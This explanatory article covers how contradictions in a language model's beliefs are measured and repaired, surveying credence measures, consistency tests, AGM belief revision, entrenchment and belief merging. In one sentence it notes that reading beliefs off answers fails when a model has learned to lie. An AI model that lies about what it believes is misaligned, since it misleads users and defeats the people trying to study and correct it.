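# How to resolve contradictions in an AI system's beliefs during training

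## What it means for a language model to contradict itself

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots run on such models. A model learns enough about the world from this text to answer questions about geography, medicine or animals, and researchers commonly describe it as having beliefs. These beliefs are not always consistent. A model may accept a statement and also its negation, or accept three statements of which at most two can be true. Users can then get conflicting answers depending on which questions they ask.

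Several training methods try to remove such contradictions. When beliefs conflict, a method has to change or drop at least one of them. Any procedure for choosing which one is a repair rule, whether it is a formal principle, a numerical score, or a shortcut that a programmer added without much thought. Logicians and philosophers debated repair rules long before language models existed.

### Reading a belief off a model

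A language model assigns probabilities to words, and a belief concerns a whole claim, so some conversion is necessary. After the question "Is it the case that emus are birds?" a model puts some probability on "yes" as the next word, some on "no", and the rest on everything else that could follow, including a polite refusal to discuss the matter. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, turn these numbers into a credence, which is a degree of belief in the form of a probability. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed"), do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and take assent as a share of the two together:

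credence in a statement = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model, asked whether a statement is true, gives a probability of 0.54 to assenting answers, 0.06 to dissenting ones and 0.40 to answers that do neither. Its credence is 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 0.9. Without the division, the figure would be 0.54, and the model would look undecided only because some of the probability went to other replies. Listing every form of assent is laborious, so Hofweber and colleagues allow an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no", though its accuracy has to be checked for each model. In a common variant, used by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the model is given the statement itself instead of a question, and the measure is the probability that it continues with "is True" or "is False".

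Philosophers dispute whether such numbers amount to belief in the full sense. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to continue text probably has no beliefs, because nothing inside it has truth as its standard of success, and that further training for truthfulness can supply that standard. For studying contradictions, it is enough to define a belief as a statement that the model treats as true. The usual measure is the normalised probability of "true" or "yes".

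Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure belief from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a small classifier on these, called a probe, to sort statements into true, false or neither. A statement counts as a belief when "true" is the most likely of the three, and the lowest "true" probability among all such statements in a subject area becomes the model's threshold for belief in that area. The third category allows for suspended judgment, which a forced yes or no would rule out. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, instead judge belief only by the answers a model gives, though they acknowledge that question-answering gives limited evidence of it.

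Another difficulty is that a model can express uncertainty either through the probability it assigns to an answer or in the wording of the answer itself. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about Beyoncé's last album. A model could assign probability 0.8 to "Cowboy Carter", or probability 1 to "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Both express the same confidence, and nobody knows which way a given model uses. Inferring beliefs from answers also fails when a model has learned to lie, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge of their own proposal.

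### When beliefs clash

A set of beliefs is contradictory when its members cannot all be true. The simplest case is a statement and its negation. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) call a model negation-consistent if it accepts exactly one of the two. When they tested Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, it answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

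The model gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation in about 87% of the test pairs, for a negation consistency score of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The much smaller 7B version of Llama-2 did better, at 0.34. Calanzone and colleagues warn that such answers depend heavily on the format of the prompt, and their scores are averages over four formats.

Tests on models newer than Llama-2 measure more finely whether a model's credence in a statement and its credence in the negation add up to one, as they should. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) examined 2,304 cases from a simulation in which copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exchange opinions. The two credences summed to 1.18 on average. In a separate test with three small models, replacing a claim with its opposite disrupted the answers two to ten times as much as rewording it without changing its meaning,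 so general sensitivity to wording does not explain the whole effect.

A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, errs in the other direction. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave it short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X. Judged by the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" as the next word, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. When the researchers had the model write its probabilities as numbers, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. Part of the contradiction therefore comes from how the probabilities are measured, and a repair based on one measurement may leave the other unchanged.

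The most obvious contradictions may be becoming rare in the strongest models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even small models tend to give a low probability of "yes" to the negated version of a question when they give a high one to the original.

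Contradictions that involve several statements are harder to catch. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) describes Macaw, a question-answering model that agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. No two of these answers conflict, so the contradiction shows only when someone asks all three questions and considers the answers together.

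### Consistency and truth

"Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" are consistent with each other, but both are false. A model could hold thousands of beliefs like these without contradicting itself. Imel and Qi point out that a model which assigns a probability of 0.5 to every claim also satisfies their test exactly. Its Brier loss, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), is 0.25 on every claim, the same as for a model with no information.

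Training can also make a model's beliefs more consistent but less accurate. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B in the ordinary way on a collection of facts with their correct labels. Its score for respecting implications among its own beliefs rose from 0.45 to 0.76, while its score for getting facts right fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The implication score counts only rules whose first half the model accepts, so wrongly rejecting a true statement need not lower it.

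Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so anyone who finds a contradiction has found at least one error without looking up any facts. This makes consistency attractive as a training signal in areas where nobody knows the correct answers. But finding a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false. If a model accepts both a statement and its negation, one belief is true and the other is false, and training that removes the true one leaves the model consistent but less well informed than before.

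### Where a repair can act

Developers can resolve contradictions when the model answers, without changing the model itself. A separate program called a solver compares the model's answers to related questions and flips some of them until they agree. Calanzone and colleagues note that this makes the answers consistent only within one run of the solver, so the same facts may come out differently in the next run. The solver also has to be available whenever the model answers questions.

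Model editing changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, so that it gives a new answer about one fact, such as the title of a singer's latest album. A person has already decided the right answer, but the model's related beliefs may also need to change. Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on artificial text in which some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They then edited single facts and compared the probabilities the model gave to related facts with those an ideal reasoner would give. The edits carried over poorly to related beliefs, so correcting one belief can make it contradict others.

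Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights over many examples at once but scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues trace many contradictions to this separate scoring, because the score doesn't depend on whether two answers agree. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself across related questions, samples or wordings. When a model learns a fact, it should also learn what the fact implies. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that learns the statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also assign a high probability to "is False" after the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

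The choice of repair rule matters more in training than at answer time. If a solver drops the wrong belief at answer time, the error affects only that set of answers. Training stores the result in the weights, where it affects later answers, including answers to questions nobody anticipated. If developers then use the model's answers as further training data, the error enters that data too. An edit to the model is just as lasting, but a person chooses its content, whereas a training run may use the rule to resolve thousands of contradictions, mostly without human review.

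What the model learns also spreads to similar cases, by design. Calanzone and colleagues expect a model that has learned the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" to infer that a cockerel can fly too. The same generalisation produces a false belief when the model applies it to a flightless bird.

### Three beliefs about emus

Suppose that a model holds these beliefs, with its credence in each:

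- Emus are birds (0.9).
- If emus are birds, emus can fly (0.7).
- Emus cannot fly (0.8).

Any two of them can stand together, but all three cannot. The credences do not fit either. However the world turns out, at most two of the three statements are true, so credences that obey the laws of probability can add up to no more than 2, and these add up to 2.4. (This takes "if" in the logician's sense, in which the second statement is false only when emus are birds and cannot fly.)

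Dropping any one belief removes the contradiction, and the two that remain then imply that the dropped one was false:

| If the model drops | it concludes that |
|---|---|
| "Emus are birds" | emus are not birds, since they cannot fly |
| "If emus are birds, emus can fly" | emus are birds that cannot fly |
| "Emus cannot fly" | emus can fly, since they are birds |

The second belief is the false one, since emus are flightless birds. But all three outcomes in the table are free of contradiction, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Hofweber and colleagues point out more generally that coherence can require a believer to change something and may not specify what to change. The repair rule is needed to make that choice.

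Dropping the belief with the lowest credence gives the right result here, but only because of the particular numbers. If the model had held the rule about flying at 0.95 and "emus cannot fly" at 0.75, the same procedure would have left it believing that emus can fly. Hase and colleagues observe that many attempts to specify which beliefs should be dropped have produced no single accepted theory.

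There are five competing views on how to handle a contradiction. According to the classical theory of belief revision, a reasoner should give up as little as possible, starting with the beliefs it holds least firmly. Theories of belief merging treat the contradictory statements as reports from different sources and combine them into one consistent result. Many machine-learning methods search for the consistent set of answers that overrides the model's own confidences least, and some then train the model on those answers. A Bayesian adjusts the degrees of belief until they fit together and fit the evidence, and need not discard any statement outright. Others hold that a reasoner does better to leave some contradictions in place, as long as it does not infer arbitrary conclusions from them.

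## Giving up as little as possible: AGM revision and entrenchment

Beliefs take work to acquire. A scientific belief may rest on years of experiments, and a language model's beliefs come from a long training run. Anyone who discards a true belief has to repeat that work or do without the belief. A contradiction also gives no reason to doubt beliefs that played no part in it. A model that learns something new about emus should not change its beliefs about Paris. A reasoner should therefore give up only what it must to restore consistency. Philosophers call this principle minimal change, or informational economy.

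The standard theory in this tradition is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. Researchers still use the framework, for instance in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025).

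### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. If a belief set contains "emus are birds" and "if emus are birds, emus can fly", it also contains "emus can fly". No person or language model draws every such conclusion, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as everything a reasoner is committed to believing, which is more than the reasoner actually believes.

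In the usual notation, K is a belief set, p and q are sentences, ¬p is "not p", and Cn(X) is everything that follows from X. AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). The result may be contradictory.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever must go to keep the result consistent.

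Revision reduces to the other two by a formula known as the Levi identity:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that emus cannot fly, a reasoner first stops believing that they can, a step called contraction, and then adds the new belief. Adding the belief is mechanical, so all the difficult choices are made during contraction.

Suppose a model believes only that emus are birds, that if emus are birds they can fly, and whatever follows from these two beliefs. It now has to remove "emus can fly". Deleting it alone is not enough, because the other two beliefs still imply it. AGM uses the remainders, which are the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply the unwanted sentence. Adding any other old belief to a remainder would bring the sentence back. Here one remainder consists of "emus are birds" and its consequences, and the only other consists of "emus are birds if and only if they can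 fly" and its consequences, which include the rule about flying.

Choosing a single remainder loses the least, but once the reasoner adds the new sentence, it has an opinion on every question its language can express. This happens because a remainder leaves open just one complete way for the world to be if the removed sentence is false, and adding the new sentence leaves only that possibility. For example, a model that learned that emus cannot fly would also acquire a belief about tomorrow's weather.

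Keeping only what all the remainders share causes the opposite problem. The two emu remainders share little beyond "if emus can fly, they are birds", which becomes trivially true once the model accepts that emus cannot fly. The model ends up believing only the new sentence and its consequences. Rott calls such revisions amnesic in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*.

The main innovation of the 1985 paper was a compromise called partial meet contraction. A selection function, written γ, picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps what those have in common. With K⊥p as the set of all remainders, the definition is:

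K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

If the function selects only the first emu remainder, the model's resulting beliefs imply that emus are flightless birds, whereas selecting only the second implies that emus are not birds.

### The six postulates and what they leave open

A revision built in this way from a partial meet contraction satisfies six conditions, the basic postulates:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
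|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it. | K * p = Cn(K * p) |
| Success | The result contains the new sentence. | p ∈ K * p |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new sentence and their joint consequences. | K * p ⊆ K + p |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner simply adds it. | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p |
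| Consistency | The result is free of contradiction unless the new sentence contradicts itself. | K * p is consistent if p is |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q |

Conversely, any operation that satisfies all six postulates is a partial meet revision for some selection function. This result is called a representation theorem. It means that anyone who accepts the postulates must choose among remainders, but can do so in many different ways.

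The six postulates leave a lot of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that satisfies all of them but can discard far more beliefs than necessary. It adds the new sentence if it is compatible with the old beliefs, and otherwise keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. A model following this rule could lose all its knowledge of history after learning one fact about emus that contradicts its beliefs. The logician Rohit Parikh proposed an extra condition that protects beliefs unconnected to the new information, and later work showed that this condition is compatible with the AGM postulates.

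Rott argues that minimal change cannot be the real basis of the theory. He compares possible revisions by listing the beliefs on which each differs from the original set, counting both losses and gains. When the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, the list for one revision never contains the whole list for another. In the emu case, a revision that leaves only "emus cannot fly" loses more than one that leaves "emus are flightless birds", but the second adds a belief that the first lacks, so neither is closer to the original set.

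One defence is to measure only the losses in the contraction step, where keeping fewer beliefs clearly gives up more. Rott replies that keeping more beliefs also generates more new ones once the reasoner adds the new sentence, and the reasoner might count those as unnecessary changes too. If he is right, "change as little as possible" gives no guidance until someone specifies which beliefs matter more.

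### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how reluctant the reasoner is to give each one up. A law of nature explains a great deal, so the reasoner should normally give up a report of a single fact first. For Gärdenfors, entrenchment reflects how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, so ranking beliefs this way is partly a judgment of their worth.

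In the notation, p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that it is less entrenched. Gärdenfors gave five postulates for the ordering:

| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The comparisons form a consistent ranking. |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | Giving up q means giving up p as well, so p cannot be the firmer of the two. |
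| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p and q), or q ≤ (p and q) | Giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of its halves. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Sentences that the reasoner does not believe rank lowest. |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths rank highest. |

Conjunctiveness and Dominance together make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker half.

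The ordering then determines what survives a contraction. When a reasoner gives up p, another belief q survives if

p < (p or q)

(If p is a logical truth, nobody can give it up, so everything stays.) "p or q" means the same as "if not p, then q", so q survives when the reasoner is more convinced that q holds even if p is false than it is of p itself.

A simpler rule would keep q whenever q is more entrenched than p. But under this rule, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one can't be given up without also giving up the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but for at least one of them, the simpler rule would make her give up both.

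Contraction by entrenchment is equivalent to partial meet contraction whose selection function follows a transitive preference among remainders. The corresponding revisions satisfy two further postulates, which together require that revising by "p and q" has the same result as revising by p and then adding q without removing anything, provided q doesn't contradict the beliefs that result from revising by p.

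An equivalent account uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The reasoner ranks these worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. A belief is well entrenched if all the worlds where it is false are far down the ranking. To revise by p, the reasoner finds the highest-ranked worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

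### Why a model's credences cannot serve as entrenchment

A developer might hope to use a model's credences as the entrenchment ordering. Two lines show that this fails:

1. Conjunctiveness requires "p and q" to be at least as entrenched as p or at least as entrenched as q.
2. If p and q are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, "p and q" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is lower than both.

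The problem also arises when beliefs aren't independent. A conjunction of two beliefs is less probable than either one whenever there is some chance of each being true without the other. With more beliefs, small doubts accumulate. A hundred independent beliefs, each with a probability of 0.99, have only about a 37% chance of all being true, yet their conjunction is as entrenched as the least entrenched of them.

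A developer can still take the order of a few basic beliefs from the model's credences and let the postulates determine how compound sentences rank. The three emu beliefs, with the same credences as before, show how this works. AGM also needs to know which sentence is new. The table shows what happens when a model holds two of the beliefs and then learns the third:

| Belief that arrives last | Belief that gives way | Result |
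|---|---|---|
| If emus are birds, emus can fly (0.7) | Emus cannot fly (0.8) | Emus are birds that can fly |
| Emus cannot fly (0.8) | If emus are birds, emus can fly (0.7) | Emus are birds that cannot fly |
| Emus are birds (0.9) | If emus are birds, emus can fly (0.7) | Emus are birds that cannot fly |

In the first row, the model has to give up the conjunction "emus are birds and cannot fly" because it contradicts the new conditional. The conjunction is only as entrenched as its less entrenched half, "emus cannot fly", so the model gives up that half and keeps "emus are birds".

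In the second row, the model has to give up "emus can fly". This sentence implies the conditional, so by Dominance it is no more entrenched than the conditional. It also follows from the conditional together with "emus are birds", so it is at least as entrenched as the less entrenched of those, which is the conditional. "Emus can fly" and the conditional are therefore equally entrenched, and the model gives up the conditional too. It keeps "emus are birds", which is more entrenched.

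The conditional has the lowest credence of the three, but it still displaces "emus cannot fly" if it comes last. The success postulate requires accepting the new belief whatever its credence, so entrenchment decides only which older beliefs to give up. Developers commonly shuffle training data, so a training method that followed AGM one example at a time could leave a model believing that emus fly because of the order in which it read the sentences.

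Rott shows that "give up the least entrenched" is not always an accurate summary of which old beliefs are lost. When two old beliefs are together equivalent to the negation of the new sentence, as in the first row, the less entrenched one is always given up. When together they imply more than that negation, the more entrenched one may be given up instead. Suppose a model ranks four possible worlds from most to least plausible: emus are flying birds, flying animals that are not birds, flightless birds, or flightless animals that are not birds. The conditional is now more entrenched than "emus are birds", because the most plausible world in which it is false ranks lower. When the model is told that emus cannot fly, it moves to the highest-ranked flightless world. Emus are birds in that world, so the model keeps the less entrenched belief and gives up the conditional. Rott considers this a problem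 with the slogan and not a defect in AGM.

### The dispute over Recovery

Contraction has its own six basic postulates. The most disputed is Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

A reasoner who gives up p gives up so little that adding p back later restores every original belief. This applies minimal change to contraction, and it fits some ordinary cases. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with.

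The Cleopatra case conflicts with Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells the reader that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. It seems reasonable for the reader to accept this without believing again in the son or the daughter, but Recovery brings both back. After the contraction the reader still holds "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", whose only support was the old belief about the son.

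*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends Recovery against such counterexamples, but accepts that some of the insight behind them is worth preserving. Recovery is also hard to replace. One candidate allows a contraction to drop a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to implying p. For belief sets, this condition implies Recovery, although it looks weaker. The simpler entrenchment rule in the example of the car and *The Tempest* does avoid Recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery is an open problem.

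The dispute over Recovery matters more for removing beliefs than for repairing contradictions. Rott points out that Recovery's effects disappear when contraction is only the first step of a revision. Recovery protects beliefs of the form "if p, then something else", which are automatically true once the reasoner accepts "not p". A developer who wants a model to forget a claim without learning its opposite would still face the Cleopatra problem.

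### Should new information always win?

Success is the most controversial of the revision postulates. If the new sentence contradicts itself, a reasoner who satisfies Success and Closure ends up believing every sentence in the language. Even a consistent sentence can be so implausible that a reasoner may reasonably refuse to accept it. This objection is serious for language models because their training text contains many false statements.

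One reply is that AGM describes only what happens after a reasoner has decided to accept something. Rott builds Success into his analysis as a basic requirement, although he acknowledges that it is too strict for a realistic theory. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, answers counterexamples more generally by arguing that AGM formalises rational revision, so a real case that violates the postulates is a case of irrational revision. This answers the evidence that people often ignore new information, but not the argument that ignoring it is sometimes rational.

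Theories of non-prioritised revision drop Success. In semi-revision, the reasoner provisionally adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older beliefs, whichever has less epistemic value. In the emu case, if beliefs with higher credence have more epistemic value, the reasoner gives up the conditional even when it arrives last. Makinson, one of the creators of AGM, proposed screened revision, in which the reasoner never gives up certain core beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. In a related approach, the reasoner accepts a new sentence only if it belongs to a set marked as credible. Selective revision allows the reasoner to accept part of a message.

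These methods depend less on the order in which information arrives, but someone must also decide which beliefs form the core or which sentences are credible. If the core contains a false belief, no correction will remove it.

### Keeping track of what the model was told

Many beliefs in a belief set are there only because other beliefs imply them. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", a belief that nobody would defend for its own sake. A belief base lists only the sentences the reasoner holds independently, so a derived belief disappears when it loses its support.

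Two bases can imply the same beliefs but give different results when revised. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains both as separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the first and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both men learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob expects her not to. AGM can reproduce this difference only if the two men have different selection functions.

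Belief bases also solve the Cleopatra case. If the reader's base contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the reader removes both to stop believing that Cleopatra had a child. If the reader later believes again that she had a child, the two removed beliefs don't return.

For a model that already contradicts itself, belief bases have a more important advantage. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, and it contains every sentence in the language. A model that accepts all three emu beliefs would have the same belief set as a model that contradicts itself about Rome, and nothing in the set would show where to begin the repair, but their belief bases would still differ. Consolidation makes a base consistent by removing enough of its more dispensable sentences. The three emu beliefs have three remainders, each consisting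 of two of the beliefs, and a reasoner who ranks the beliefs by credence drops the conditional no matter which belief arrived last. Developers who look for contradictions in a trained model usually have a list of clashing answers with no new belief among them, so consolidation fits their problem better than revision does.

Bases are also easier to compute with. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that a base can be finite, whereas belief sets are infinite for any non-trivial set of initial beliefs. It also reports that AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every large case quickly. A finite base does not entirely remove that difficulty, since checking a long list of sentences for contradictions is hard in general. It is unclear what the base of a language model would contain. The training data consists of explicit sentences, but the weights contain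 no separate record of which beliefs came directly from the text and which the model inferred.

### Revising more than once

AGM describes a single revision. The reasoner begins with beliefs and an entrenchment ordering and ends with new beliefs, but the theory doesn't determine the new ordering, which the reasoner needs to resolve the next conflict. This omission is serious for training, which adjusts a model over many steps.

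Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be true if something else were true. Suppose a model believes that emus are birds and that they live in Australia, and would still believe they live in Australia if it stopped believing they are birds. It is told that emus are not birds, and then receives a correction saying that they are. Although neither message mentioned Australia, the model could now believe that emus do not live there. Both steps would satisfy AGM, which lets the ordering change in any way after the first step.

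Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to prevent such results. In the table, K stands for the beliefs together with their ordering, and the equals sign means that the resulting beliefs are the same:

| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | Learning a general claim and then a more specific one has the same result as learning the specific one alone. |
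| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | A later message that contradicts an earlier one cancels it. |
| DP3 | If K * q implies p, then (K * p) * q implies p | If learning q alone would lead to belief in p, learning p first does not prevent this. |
| DP4 | If K * q does not imply ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not imply ¬p | If learning q alone would not lead to disbelief in p, learning p first does not cause it. |

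DP2 resolves the example. The correction contradicts the first message, so the result is the same as if the model had received only the correction. The model already believed that emus are birds, so it still believes that they live in Australia. DP1 applies if the model first learns that emus are birds and then that they are flightless birds. The result is the same as if it had received only the second message. For DP3, suppose that learning that emus have feathers would convince the model that they are birds. If it first learns that they are birds and then that they have feathers, it should still believe that they are birds.

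Learning p doesn't change the order among the possible worlds where p is true, or the order among those where p is false. Worlds where p is true may rise relative to worlds where p is false, but they may not fall. How far they should rise is disputed, and rules such as conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision differ on this.

The four postulates are also controversial. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* connects the intuition behind DP2 with Recovery, so doubts about one may extend to the other. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that the postulates conflict with Parikh's condition protecting unrelated beliefs. A developer who wants a model's opinions about Paris to survive a correction about emus, and also wants the model to handle a long series of corrections sensibly, therefore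 cannot simply adopt both sets of conditions.

### Could training data supply the ordering?

AGM requires an entrenchment ordering but provides little guidance on where to get one. Almeida and Casals name this as one of the main gaps between the theory and working systems, along with the amount of computation required.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, suggest where a language model's entrenchment ordering could come from. Their benchmark asks models to defend opposite sides of public controversies and measures whether they take the same position both times. A model that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, scored about 7 out of 100 for consistency because it generally argued for whichever side the prompt requested. The researchers attribute this to the variety of viewpoints in the text, and propose that the same variety could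 show how firmly a model should hold each belief. In their example, the model would hold "vaccines are good for society" strongly and "technology is an inherent good" weakly. A training method that combined such an ordering with AGM revision might produce consistent beliefs during pretraining and reduce the need for large sets of examples of good behaviour.

Agreement in the training data is a questionable measure of entrenchment. A false claim that many websites copy would become hard to remove, while a well-supported scientific result that few people write about would be easy to give up. The formal problem with probabilities could also return. If entrenchment were the share of texts that support a statement, a conjunction could have less support than either of its halves, which would violate Conjunctiveness. A developer would first need to convert the agreement into a proper ordering, for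 example by using it to rank possible worlds.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet build such a method. The more basic reason they give is that a neural network stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers, and researchers have no operators that measure contradiction or logical consequence between those patterns. AGM revision has to determine when one belief contradicts another and what follows from a set of beliefs, which logicians can do for sentences in a formal language.

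## Treating a contradiction as a disagreement between sources: belief merging

Belief merging treats a contradiction in a model's beliefs as a disagreement between sources, since those beliefs come from many documents by different writers. It gives no source priority for arriving last. AGM revision, by contrast, always accepts the newest sentence, so its results can depend on the order in which a model reads its training documents. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, reserve revision for when one piece of information takes precedence over another, and merging for when several sources conflict and none takes precedence.

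Sources often disagree about only part of what they report, and combining the rest can yield conclusions that no single source supports. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an abstract example, which can be illustrated with emus. Suppose one document states that emus are birds and that if they live in Australia, dingoes hunt them. A second states that emus are birds and live in Australia. A third states only that emus are not birds. The undisputed statements together imply that dingoes hunt emus, which does not follow from any one document. A method that follows the majority also accepts that emus are birds, because two of the three documents state it.

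### The nine postulates

Konieczny and Pino Pérez represent each source by a belief base K. A profile E is a collection of belief bases that can repeat, so two sources with the same opinion count as two. The integrity constraint μ is a sentence that the result must satisfy whatever the sources contain. Δμ(E) is the result of merging E under μ. In the table, ⋀E is the content of all the bases taken together, ⊨ means "implies", ≡ means "is equivalent to", and ⊔ combines two profiles and keeps duplicates.

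| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ | The result satisfies the integrity constraint. |
| IC1 | If μ is consistent, then Δμ(E) is consistent | The result is free of contradiction unless the constraint contradicts itself. |
| IC2 | If ⋀E is consistent with μ, then Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ | If nothing conflicts, merging keeps everything. |
| IC3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂) | Only the content of the sources matters, not how they phrase it. |
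| IC4 | If K₁ ⊨ μ and K₂ ⊨ μ, then Δμ({K₁, K₂}) is consistent with K₁ if and only if it is consistent with K₂ | Merging two sources does not favour either one. |
| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) | A possible world that wins in each of two groups also wins when the groups combine. |
| IC6 | If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, then Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) | If the two groups have any winners in common, no other world wins when they combine. |
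| IC7 | Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) | A winner still wins under a stricter constraint, as long as it satisfies that constraint. |
| IC8 | If Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, then Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) ⊨ Δμ₁(E) | If any earlier winner satisfies the stricter constraint, no new winners appear. |

Revision is a special case of merging. If K is the only source and the new sentence is the integrity constraint, any operator that satisfies the nine postulates produces an AGM revision:

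K * μ = Δμ(K)

Merging never gives up an integrity constraint, so a new sentence treated as one is always accepted. Suppose a model believes that emus are birds and can fly, and then reads that they cannot fly. If the new sentence is the constraint, the model has to accept it. If it is a second source, it counts for no more than the old beliefs. A common merging method, which adds up distances, then keeps "emus are birds", since neither source contradicts it, and leaves open whether emus can fly. After two more documents report that emus cannot fly, the method accepts that they cannot, regardless of the order of the documents.

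Merging can be described equivalently using possible worlds. For each profile, an operator that satisfies the nine postulates ranks the worlds by plausibility, and the merged result is whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds among those that satisfy μ. A merging operator can build this ranking from the sources by measuring how far each world is from what they report, whereas in AGM someone has to supply it.

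### Measuring distance from the sources

A distance-based operator requires a distance between worlds. The Hamming distance is the number of basic statements on which two worlds differ, while the drastic distance is 0 if the worlds are identical and 1 otherwise. The distance from a world to a source is the distance to the nearest world consistent with that source, so if a source has no information on a question, a world's answer to that question doesn't affect its distance from the source.

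The operator then combines each world's distances from all the sources. It can add them and choose the world with the smallest sum. Another method, leximax, sorts each world's distances from largest to smallest. Between two worlds, it chooses the one with the smaller distance at the first place where their lists differ. Both methods satisfy all nine postulates with any choice of distance, but comparing worlds only by their largest distance does not.

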